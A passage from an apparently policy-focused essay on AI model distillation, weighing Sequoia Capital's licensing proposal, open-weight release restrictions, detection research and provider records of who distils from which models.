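Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* develops a similar idea. The investment firm objects that the abilities of American models now reach Western developers indirectly, through Chinese models. It proposes giving some American developers a legal way to learn from frontier models, but does not specify who would qualify, what they would pay, which abilities would be off limits, or how far their access would lag behind the newest models.

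If fewer companies released strong weights, more developers would have to use closed APIs, and providers' reports would cover more of the world's distillation. But an American restriction alone would still leave Kimi and Qwen, two of the four open-weight families in the known cases. It would also make detection research harder. Rawat and colleagues, for example, used open-weight teachers and students in their controlled experiments.

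Leaving open-weight releases unrestricted would let more data generation move to private machines. It would also give independent testers more teachers and students to examine, though their tests still would not show who ran the teacher.

A licensing system like the one Tan and Sequoia suggest would give providers records of permitted distillation, including who did it and how much data they took. But the owners of closed models may not agree to sell licenses. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to build competing models, and a licensed open-weight competitor would threaten the price premium that Tan wants to preserve. If a licensed developer published its model's weights, the records would also not cover second-hand distillation from that model.
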